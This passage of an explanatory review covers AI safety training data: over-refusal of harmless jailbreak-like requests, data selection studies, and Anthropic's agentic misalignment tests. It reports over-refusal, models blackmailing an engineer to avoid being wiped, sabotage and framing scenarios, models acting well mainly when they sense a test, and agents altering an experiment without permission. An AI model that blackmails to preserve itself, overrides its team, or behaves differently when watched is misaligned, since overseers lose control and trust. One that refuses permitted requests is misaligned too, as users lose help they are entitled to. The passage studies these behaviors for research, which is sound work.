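Gupta and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with and without harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. After training without them, the model refused 84 percent of such requests, up from 22 percent before training. When the training data included one for every harmful request, the model refused 49 percent. These harmless requests shared the jailbreaks' style but were not matched to them by subject.

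Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) matched harmless requests more closely to harmful ones in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". Training with 248 of these examples led to fewer false refusals than training with about 22,000 general instructions. One model refused 96 percent of a set of school mathematics problems after training with the general instructions, but 1 percent after training with the matched examples.

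The figures below are percentages. Xue and colleagues' "without" condition used the general instructions, and their starting models were versions with safety training removed.

| Experiment | Harmless refused, without lookalikes | Harmless refused, with lookalikes | Harmful answered, without lookalikes | Harmful answered, with lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 83.8 | 49.0 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
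| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 90.0 | 66.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Xue and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 57.2 | 21.1 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Xue and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 43.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 32.9 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 12.3 |

The tests differ too much to rank the results, but in every row false refusals fell and harmful answers rose. Xue and colleagues also varied how closely the harmless examples matched the harmful ones. With the closest matches, the model refused 21 percent of ordinary requests and answered 8 percent of harmful ones. With looser matches, it refused 55 to 60 percent and answered about 4 percent. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misclassify a response that apologises and then helps.

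### Why a correct label may not be enough

In the theory of teaching sets, one correct label permanently eliminates every rule that contradicts it. But when a network learns by small adjustments, a label only changes the network's behavior somewhat, and other examples can undo that change.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied this effect. For a harmless lookalike, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A training step on harmful requests changes $m$ by roughly

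$$\eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}}) \cdot g_{\text{harm}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss gradient from the harmful requests, and the other two are the gradients for refusing and answering the lookalike. Chen and colleagues found that $g_{\text{harm}}$ usually lines up better with $g_{\text{refuse}}$. A step that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests then also makes it more likely to refuse the lookalike.

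Refusals also tend to resemble one another, so their gradients add up, while the gradients from helpful answers point in many directions. A hundred equal steps in one direction end up 100 steps from the start, but a hundred in unrelated directions end up only about 10 steps away.

Their method, GOAL, finds the main directions that harmful requests share and removes them from each lookalike's gradient. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. They trained on 200 harmful requests, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 lookalikes. On a hard over-refusal test, Llama 2 7B answered 26 percent of harmless requests before training, 66 percent after ordinary training on these examples and 77 percent with GOAL. Most of the gain therefore came from the examples. With Gemma 7B, however, ordinary training lowered the figure from 62 to 58 percent, while GOAL raised it to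 70.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, also found that adding lookalikes had uneven results. They mixed 250 of them into a training set of 21,000 other examples. The false refusal rate on one test fell from 66 to 47 percent for Qwen2.5 7B but stayed at 41 percent for Llama 3 8B.

The same 250 lookalikes worked better in an earlier stage that pushed the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart. False refusals fell to 29 and 15 percent, and safety scores on harmful requests dropped by at most two points. But the extra stage lowered the general quality of answers. An AI judge preferred the resulting models' answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained models only 46 percent of the time.

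## Training on a small selected dataset

The refusal experiments added boundary examples to existing data. A developer can also train on a small part of a large pool of examples. This works only if she chooses the part well, and most methods select for quality or variety rather than for closeness to a boundary.

### LIMA and its 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or edited most of the rest themselves. They hypothesized that a model learns nearly all its knowledge before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly shows it what style to answer in.

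On 300 prompts, people rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and they usually preferred its answers to those of a model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The model failed on only 4 of 20 prompts unlike anything in its training set.

These results concern the general quality of answers, and a preference test can miss serious errors. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's examples or 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA-trained model got 14.7 percent right and the mathematics-trained model got 46.5 percent. GPT-4o, as judge, still preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84 percent of the time. About 100 examples were enough to teach the format of an answer, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

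Careful selection may also have mattered less than it seemed. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Long Is More for Alignment*, simply took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. According to two AI judges, the resulting models beat those trained on LIMA's examples. (The judges may themselves favor long answers.)

Only 13 of LIMA's training examples showed a full or partial refusal of a harmful request, and most of the others were ordinary questions far from any boundary. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when a request implied its harmful purpose without stating it.

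### Finding features related to safety

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a dataset of 2,400 examples for refusals. Half pair a harmful prompt with a safe response, and the rest pair a harmful-sounding but harmless prompt with a helpful response. They chose the prompts with a *sparse autoencoder*.

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts this list into a longer one, here 32 times as long, in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry is called a *feature*, and many features correspond to a recognisable topic, such as biological weapons or copyright. A prompt counts as having a feature if the feature is above zero for at least one of the prompt's tokens.

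Some features only track punctuation or sentence structure. To find the ones related to safety, Li and colleagues compared a set of harmful prompts with a set of general instructions. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of the harmful prompts and a share $q$ of the general ones, its score is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. They kept every feature with a positive score.

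This formula favors rare features that are specific to harmful prompts. A feature found in 2 percent of harmful prompts and 0.1 percent of general ones scores 3.0. A feature found in 60 percent of harmful prompts and 50 percent of general ones scores 0.4, although the difference in percentage points is larger. Some irrelevant features still get positive scores, such as a feature for academic jobs, because harmful prompts often involve academic role-play.

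### Choosing prompts and rewriting them

The next step applies a version of the greedy set-cover method to these features. Long prompts have more features, so the plain method would mostly choose long prompts. Li and colleagues therefore divide by length and repeatedly choose the prompt with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{safety features not yet covered}}{\text{number of words}}.$$

A 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th because it involves several risks, while a 212-word request for an algorithm to justify violent protests ranked 18,773rd because it repeats one theme. A set of 1,200 harmful prompts chosen this way covered 91.7 percent of the features that a language model judged to concern safety, compared with 70.8 percent for 1,200 chosen at random.

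For the harmless half, Li and colleagues chose 1,200 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and made them harder:

1. A language model rewrites the prompt to make it sound more dangerous.
2. A safety classifier labels the new version. If the classifier considers it safe, the prompt is too easy and goes back for another rewrite.
3. If the classifier objects, a second model judges whether the prompt really is harmful. A harmful prompt also goes back, with an explanation.
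4. Once a prompt alarms the classifier but passes the judge, another model writes a response that helps with the harmless part and avoids the risky part.

One of the examples in the rewriting instructions is a question about how to clean up spilled alcohol in a bar without anyone noticing. A professional reviewer checked 200 of the finished prompts and accepted 91 percent.

### Results for two models

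Li and colleagues trained two models that had no prior safety training, a version of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. They compared their dataset with TRIDENT-Core and TRIDENT-Edge, which contain only harmful prompts, and with WildJailbreak, which also contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. "Unsafe" is the average percentage of unsafe responses over six sets of harmful prompts, and "refused" is the average percentage of refusals over five sets of harmless ones. The score is the harmonic mean of $100 - \text{unsafe}$ and $100 - \text{refused}$.

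| Training set | Llama: unsafe | Llama: refused | Llama: score | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: refused | Qwen: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 82.32 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 87.09 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 | 64.34 | 5.1 | 35.4 | 76.91 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 66.96 | 2.8 | 40.3 | 73.95 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 67.84 | 4.2 | 35.3 | 77.25 |
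| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 65.48 | 3.9 | 37.4 | 75.83 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 71.46 | 10.2 | 33.2 | 76.63 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 79.38 | 10.1 | 28.5 | 79.67 |

Both models score best after training on the new dataset, but they give fewer unsafe responses after training on any of the TRIDENT sets. On one set of jailbreaks, Qwen gave unsafe responses 26 percent of the time after training on the new dataset and 9 percent after training on all of TRIDENT-Edge. The score weights harmful answers and false refusals equally, so a developer who considers harmful answers much worse might prefer TRIDENT.

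For Llama, the new dataset's lead over the full WildJailbreak set depends on a single test of over-refusal, FalseReject. Li and colleagues modelled their rewriting process on the one used to create FalseReject, and Llama refused 11 percent of the test's prompts after training on their dataset, compared with 49 percent after training on WildJailbreak. Without that test, WildJailbreak would lead by 82.4 to 79.5 for Llama, while the new dataset would still lead by 86.1 to 83.8 for Qwen. The Llama result also depends on the autoencoder. When Li and colleagues repeated the process with an autoencoder further trained on safety text, Llama's score fell to 79.39, within 0.01 of its score with WildJailbreak.

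Fine-tuning on the 2,400 examples took 0.99 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues give 11.5 GPU-hours for TRIDENT-Core and 289.2 for WildJailbreak, but these figures are for training with each dataset's original recipe. The TRIDENT recipe uses seven passes through the data, and the WildJailbreak recipe mixes in a large general dataset. In the runs behind the table, every model trained for two passes on its own dataset alone, so the WildJailbreak run processed about 109 times as many examples as the run on the 2,400 examples.

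### What the selection contributed

The TRIDENT sets have no harmless lookalikes, so the table doesn't show whether the new dataset did better because of how Li and colleagues chose the prompts or because of the lookalikes. They also trained Llama on 2,400 examples of each half alone:

| 2,400 training examples | Unsafe | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, random | 2.3 | 52.0 | 64.34 |
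| Harmful prompts, selected | 2.1 | 56.5 | 60.26 |
| Harmless lookalikes only | 27.4 | 18.1 | 76.96 |
| Half selected harmful, half lookalikes | 4.4 | 27.7 | 82.32 |

Selecting the harmful prompts hardly changed the rate of unsafe responses and slightly increased false refusals. The large improvement came from the lookalikes, as it did with political requests.

Feature selection did help in another experiment, which used 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core and a learning rate one-tenth as high. Unsafe responses averaged 8.9 percent after feature selection and 13.1 percent after random selection. But the experiment did not measure over-refusal, so the model may have been safer only because it refused more. A set chosen to cover as few features as possible averaged 13.2 percent, about the same as random selection, which is hard to explain if coverage caused the improvement.

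There is better evidence that selection matters for the lookalikes. When a language model instead of the score decided which features concern safety, false refusals rose from 27.7 to 39.1 percent for Llama and from 15.9 to 18.8 percent for Qwen, with little change in unsafe responses. However, neither version tests random selection, which would require randomly chosen harmless prompts rewritten the same way.

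### Comparisons with random selection

Random selection is a demanding baseline for general instruction data too. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, chose up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million. Most earlier studies had chosen about 10,000 from pools of up to 200,000. The table shows the average score on seven tests after training Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples:

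| How the examples were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Similarity to target examples, using the model's own representations (RDS+) | 50.9 |
| By people, for the Tülu 2 model | 49.5 |
| Similarity to target examples, using a small embedding model | 48.0 |
| At random, with equal shares from each source | 47.5 |
| Similarity to target examples, using a large embedding model | 45.3 |
| Medium difficulty for the model | 41.3 |
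| Greatest difficulty for the model | 36.6 |
| Instruction helps least in predicting the response | 35.7 |

The winning method, RDS+, is simple. The developer supplies some tens or hundreds of examples of the tasks she cares about. The model reads each of these and each example in the pool, and RDS+ averages its internal representations of the tokens, with weights that depend on their position. This gives one vector per example. RDS+ then measures similarity by the angle between vectors,

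$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

and lets the developer's examples take turns picking the most similar remaining item in the pool. With 326,000 examples, RDS+ did about as well as training on the whole pool. Below that size, the computing time it needs would have been better spent training on more random examples.

RDS+ also depends on the developer's examples being representative. When Ivison and colleagues replaced them with prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat questions, the average score stayed high at 50.4. But when they did the same with a newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 67.3, well below the 74.7 for random selection. They did not test safety.

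Feature coverage has since done well on general data. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) chose 50,000 examples from a pool of 939,000. The method also uses a sparse autoencoder, but further examples of a feature still count, each adding less than the one before. If the value of a feature were the square root of the number of examples that have it, the first example would add 1 and the fifth would add 0.24. The method also gives more weight to examples that a separate model rates highly, and limits how many examples of each length it can choose.

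With Qwen3 8B, this gave an average score of 61.6, compared with 57.3 for 50,000 randomly chosen examples and 56.5 for the full pool. Most of the gain over the full pool came from open-ended questions, while scores on tests with definite answers were almost equal. One rival selection method did worse than random selection at all three model sizes.

Without a random baseline, a study can overstate the benefit of selection. Han and Huang (2026, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*) used five methods to choose 10 percent of each of two datasets, and an AI judge preferred all the resulting models to ones trained on the full datasets. The study did not compare them with models trained on a random 10 percent, so training on less data could explain part of the improvement.

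Han and Huang's own method looks for examples that make related tasks easier when the model sees them in its prompt. These were rarely the examples the model found hardest. The top tenth by difficulty and the top tenth by usefulness shared 10 percent of their members in one dataset and 14 percent in the other, when chance alone would give 10. (Over the full rankings, difficulty and usefulness had a modest positive correlation, although the paper's abstract calls it negative.)

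### How much the number of examples matters

Extra examples add little if they repeat what the dataset already covers. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compares training on 57,380 correct solutions to mathematics problems with training on one solution for each of the 8,739 problems. For four of the five student models, the two scores differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The fifth model's score fell from 23.2 to 18.0 percent.

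More data can make a model worse. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on solutions to reasoning problems. Tripling the number of solutions per problem lowered its average score from 36.8 to 31.7. Replacing the original solutions with an equal number of others, chosen because Llama assigned them the highest probability, raised the score to 41.5. Solutions from a much larger model gave 38.8, so the best training examples depended on the model being trained.

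In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of examples and the teacher. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to explain the decisions of a security policy that allows or blocks requests from AI agents based on ten facts about each request. Each explanation had to be a set of facts that forces the decision, with no unnecessary facts. For example, if the policy blocks an email that would send passwords to a public website, a complete explanation might need three facts: the tool, the destination and the presence of passwords. The student couldn't see the policy, but it could test up to 30 altered requests or sets of facts.

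One teacher was an algorithm that removes each fact in turn and leaves it out if the rest are still enough. The others were two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the researchers kept only their correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct explanations in each training run:

| Teacher | Training episodes | Policy used in training | Three new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
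| Algorithm | 2,000 | 92 | 48 |
| Algorithm | 148 | 69, 88, 97 | 40, 56, 44 |
| Frontier models | 148 | 53, 41, 36 | 50, 58, 54 |

On the familiar policy, the student trained on 2,000 episodes did better than two of the three algorithm-taught students trained on 148, and worse than the third. Arunkumar and colleagues report a gain of 23 points from the larger set, but that is relative to the weakest of the three runs. The three runs average 84, so the gain could be much smaller. The kind of teacher clearly mattered more than the number of episodes, since the worst algorithm-taught student beat the best one taught by frontier models.

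On new policies, the students taught by frontier models did slightly better than the student trained on 2,000 episodes. They tended to name few facts, which helps when a policy depends on only a few, but they never gave an exact explanation for the one new policy with ten facts. The algorithm-taught students had learned a routine of about ten checks and used it even on a policy with only three facts. More episodes of the same kind wouldn't have corrected this, because the routine fits every training episode.

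### Coverage and closeness to the boundary

*Coverage* is how many of the relevant kinds of case a training set contains. A set can have good coverage without any examples near a boundary. Suppose a chatbot receives 50 types of request, each with its own refusal threshold on the scale from 1 to 100. If the developer shows one refused request with a score of 95 from each type, she covers all 50 types, but each threshold could still be anywhere from 1 to 95. If she instead shows an answer at 69 and a refusal at 70 for one type, she fixes that threshold exactly but teaches nothing about the other 49. If all the thresholds are somewhere in the middle of the scale, a complete teaching set needs 100 examples, two for each type.

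Selecting examples for coverage can drop one example from a contrast pair. A question about the history of nerve agents and a request for help making one may share most of their features. Once the greedy method has chosen either prompt, the other adds few new features and falls in the ranking. Li and colleagues partly avoid this by selecting harmful and harmless prompts separately, so both sets can cover the same topic. But they don't match the prompts in pairs, and their rewriting process finds prompts that a safety classifier gets wrong. Those prompts may not be close to the boundary of the model they train.

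As with win rates, a high average score doesn't show that a dataset is a teaching set. While choosing the size of their dataset, Li and colleagues tested Llama on new harmless prompts from their own rewriting process, and it refused 1.4 percent of them. On the five outside tests, it refused an average of 27.7 percent. A developer who saw only the first figure would have thought that over-refusal was nearly solved. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) raises the related problem that examples chosen to improve one task can also change behavior that the task's score doesn't measure.

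Any two learners that fit every example in a true teaching set must learn the same rule. After training on the same 2,400 examples, Llama refused 35 percent of the safe questions in XSTest and Qwen refused 19 percent. Either the examples did not fully determine the boundary, or at least one model did not fit them all. A developer can look for gaps in the examples by training several models on one dataset and collecting the requests they disagree on. Agreement is weaker evidence that the examples have no gaps, because models with similar biases can all learn the same wrong rule.

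## Training Claude on near-copies of a test and on different ethical questions

An AI agent with access to email and files that misjudges a boundary can give a bad answer, as a chatbot would, but it can also act on its misjudgment without anyone asking it to. Anthropic has tried several ways of training its Claude models not to act this way, and some other examples were more useful than those closest to the test.

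### The agentic misalignment tests

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that tempt an agent to do something clearly wrong. In one, the model handles email for an organization and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that the leadership has approved wiping it, and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can let the wipe go ahead or threaten to expose him.

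Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its report on pre-release testing of that model, describes two later additions. In one, the agent can sabotage a competing AI's research, and in the other, it can frame a user for serious crimes. Anthropic has never seen Claude do anything comparable in real use, but all the leading models in the original study were surprisingly likely to blackmail someone. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of its later training work, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4.

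These models often wrote that blackmail was unethical and then justified it by citing their goal.

### 10,000 correct demonstrations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the training experiments in more detail. Most of the experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, which finished its initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so its initial training data could not have included descriptions of the test.

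They began with near-copies of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The model responded to them, and an AI judge kept only the transcripts in which it avoided the unethical option. This left about 10,000 demonstrations, or 30 million tokens. Fine-tuning on them lowered the average rate of misaligned actions on the three tests only from 22 percent to 15 percent.

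According to the theory of teaching sets, 10,000 correct examples this close to the test should have eliminated most of the wrong rules. One possible reason they didn't is that the model was trained on its own transcripts, and it already resisted most of the time, so the surviving ones contained little that was new to it. The filter may also have removed the most useful scenarios. If the model gave in on every attempt at a scenario, no transcript of it survived, just as the political requests that the model would not refuse dropped out of its training data.

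Kutasov and colleagues then changed the responses by giving the model instructions while it generated them and removing those instructions before training. The best version of the instructions told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. The researchers used the same kind of filter to keep only responses that resisted. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and increasing the dataset from about 29 to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1 percent.

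Two published excerpts show the difference. In the first, from the ordinary data, an agent that inspects damaged ships has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It discusses its goals at length and rejects sabotage in a sentence near the end. In the second, from the data with temporary instructions, an agent has a chance to alter its performance figures. It explains that this would falsify records, and decides to say openly that it is being judged unfairly. Both agents behave correctly, so both responses would get the same yes-or-no label.

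Kutasov and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to "stop at nothing" and keeping it in the training examples, followed by well-behaved responses. They say this lowered the misalignment rate further but give no figure. Such examples show that the agent should behave well even when its instructions push it to misbehave, which examples with neutral instructions don't show.

### Advice to a user with a dilemma

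In the next dataset, "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude only gives advice, and it has no tools and faces no shutdown.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act faster. A person must currently approve any measure that affects more than 10 percent of the network's capacity, a rule adopted after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the approval delay, and the architect asks whether the limit should be 20 or 25 percent. Claude declines to pick a number. It suggests automating small, reversible measures, keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service, and looking for ways to speed up approval.

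Kutasov and colleagues made the data in six steps, using Claude's *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should think and behave:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude write the user's message.
4. Have Claude revise the message to make it more realistic, for instance by removing background that a real user would leave out.
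5. Generate a response under temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section, and have it rewrite the response to fit the section better.

They also trained models on versions of the data that left out step 4 or step 6:

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
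| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | not given | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | not given | 19% |

(The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* says that the advice data reduced the rate to zero, but the comparison with step 6 implies about 1 percent.)

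The difficult advice matched the larger set of near-copies with one twenty-eighth of the tokens, but only after the final rewrite. Without that rewrite, the rate was 19 percent, close to the rate with no extra training, so changing the subject from the model's dilemmas to the user's was not enough on its own. The effect of step 4 was within the margin of error.

The model trained on difficult advice also did better than both near-copy models on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. In this assessment, one AI model plays the users and controls the surroundings of the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for many kinds of bad behavior. The advice-trained model had the best overall score for misaligned behavior of those that Kutasov and colleagues compared.

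This result depends on how the learner connects one case to another, which the theory takes as given. If a model learned separate rules for giving advice and for acting, no amount of advice data would change its actions. Claude Sonnet 4 evidently carried something over from giving advice to acting, but the developers could learn this only by trying it.

The advice data was also closer to the test than its new subject matter suggests, because the underlying temptation was similar. The process started from a description of the behavior that worried the researchers, which was a willingness to take extreme action for the model's own interests. Claude then chose which principles of the constitution were relevant to that behavior.

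### Models that recognize the test

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then took only two deceptive actions in about 52,000 test prompts. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. Opus 4.5 never trained on the near-copies, but the two models differ in many other ways.

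Sonnet 4.5 also often noticed that it was being tested. On 100 scenarios very similar to its training data, it said so more than 80 percent of the time and never took a misaligned action. Anthropic then found patterns in the model's internal activity that represent ideas such as "fake content" or "fictional scenario", and suppressed them as it ran. The model mentioned tests less often, and when some patterns were suppressed, it took misaligned actions in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. Suppressing ten random patterns caused no misaligned actions.

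The rule "behave well when the situation looks staged" fits every near-copy as well as the intended rule does. The experiment suggests that Sonnet 4.5 partly followed such a rule, but the rule doesn't explain all the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the same scenarios with nothing suppressed. On the test about framing someone for crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested only 10 percent of the time, and suppressing the patterns never led to a misaligned action. Other parts of its training could also have made it suspicious.

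The problem was worse for Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* says that the model's awareness of being tested "largely invalidated" the three scenarios. Anthropic later reported that Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model after it had perfect scores on the agentic misalignment evaluation, but Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence about how it would behave in a real situation.

### Reasons, quality, variety and gaps

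Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining *why* an action is right teaches more than showing the action. The fall from 15 to 3 percent fits this, since the scenarios were of the same kind and the better responses contained more ethical reasoning. But the temporary instructions changed both the content of the responses and the amount of explanation. They may also have kept the filter from removing some hard scenarios, because a model with these instructions is more likely to resist. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset. This rules out the number of transcripts as the cause, but the datasets may still have differed in difficulty.

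The final rewrite raises the same question, because it could have added reasons, corrected bad advice, or made the answers more careful and specific. The researchers could isolate the effect of the reasons by deleting them from the rewritten answers and training on the advice that remains, but they report no such experiment. The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that response quality matters, because two separate comparisons support it.

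It is also unclear what the reasons change in the model. Before training, a typical response in the Kyle scenario called blackmail an ethical gray area and went ahead. After training on difficult advice, the model listed five options, including blackmail, considered each one and accepted the wipe. Perhaps it had learned better values. Or perhaps it had learned to write out the alternatives before acting, which could help only as long as it has the space to do so. (The training data had the model's private reasoning switched off, so all the reasons were in text that the user could see.)

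Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues gives some separate evidence that variety helps. They trained the model on chats in which a user made a harmful request, using reinforcement learning to reward good responses. In some of the chats, they added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied standing instructions, but left the user's request unchanged. With these additions, the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypot tests, even though no task required the tools. If safety examples never mention tools, they are consistent with refusing harmful requests only when there are no tools, and the added descriptions rule that out. The experiment changed the tools and the instructions together, so it can't show which one mattered.

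Nearly all the safety examples Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models were chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues argue that the bad behavior arose because a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on its initial training, which included many stories about AI systems that turn on people. In a version of the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced blackmail.

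They consider it less likely that Anthropic's own rewards had encouraged the behavior, partly because alignment improved during reinforcement learning. But those runs used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so they can't show what happens when a model is also rewarded for completing difficult work, which was one of the possible causes.

A gap in coverage can explain why the problem arose, but not why some remedies worked better than others. The near-copies filled the gap directly, with agents, tools and temptations, but training on ordinary responses to them achieved little. The difficult advice nearly solved the problem, even though it consisted of chats, a format that Claude's training already had plenty of.

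The two datasets also differ in subject, format, length and method of production, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. Kutasov and colleagues report no near-copies that went through the same final rewrite as the other dataset. With that rewrite, the near-copies might have needed far fewer than 85 million tokens. All the rates measure misaligned actions, so they would not show whether an agent had become too cautious to take a legitimate step on its own.

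Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, using its own tests and constitution. Kutasov and colleagues say that other developers might get different results. Outside researchers can no longer learn much by repeating the public tests on current models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompts for ethical reasoning, tested four models on the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and none of the models took the harmful action. It calls for harder and less public scenarios.

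Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, an agent objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Several recent Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission, though they told the team what they had done. Because the researchers were looking for failures and ran each model only 20 times, the results show that such behavior still occurs but not how common it is.

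### When the written principles conflict

Step 6 assumes that the constitution implies a best response. But the principles in a *model specification*, a document like the constitution that tells a model how to behave, can conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a large-scale search for such conflicts.

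The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, an AI model wrote a request that put the two values in conflict, along with versions in which the user favored one of them. In one request, an internet company asks whether it should charge low-income communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests and focused on about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

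Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favoring it, and then placed each response on the scale. The disagreement on a request is

$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\bigl(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v\bigr),$$

where $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ for value $v$ and SD is the standard deviation. If six models score 5 and the other six score 2, $D$ is 1.5, the cut-off for high disagreement. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and the models as a group diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

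Models from different companies might disagree because their developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three AI judges read the specification and decided by majority whether each response complied. The table covers 1,000 requests of each kind, and a response fails if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous:

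| Requests | All five pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative. All five answers failed more often when the models disagreed, even though five very different answers should be more likely to include an acceptable one. This happened on 0.7 percent of the requests with the least disagreement among the OpenAI models and 9.7 percent of those with the most. Some of the increase could be because hard requests cause both disagreement and mistakes. Even on the requests with the most disagreement, at least one answer passed about 90 percent of the time, so most disagreements do not show that the specification is impossible to follow.

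Zhang and colleagues did find real conflicts when they read individual cases. Under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also restrict dangerous information. If a risky request could come from a legitimate researcher, answering it can violate the restriction and refusing it can violate the assumption of good intentions. In other cases, the specification was too vague to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives, but the judges passed every response.

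The judges themselves disagreed about what the specification requires. Claude Sonnet 4 objected to 48 percent of the responses, while the other two objected to about 36 percent each. Any two judges agreed 72 percent of the time on average, but with these rates of objection they would agree 52 percent of the time by chance. The usual measure of agreement, *kappa*, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42,$$

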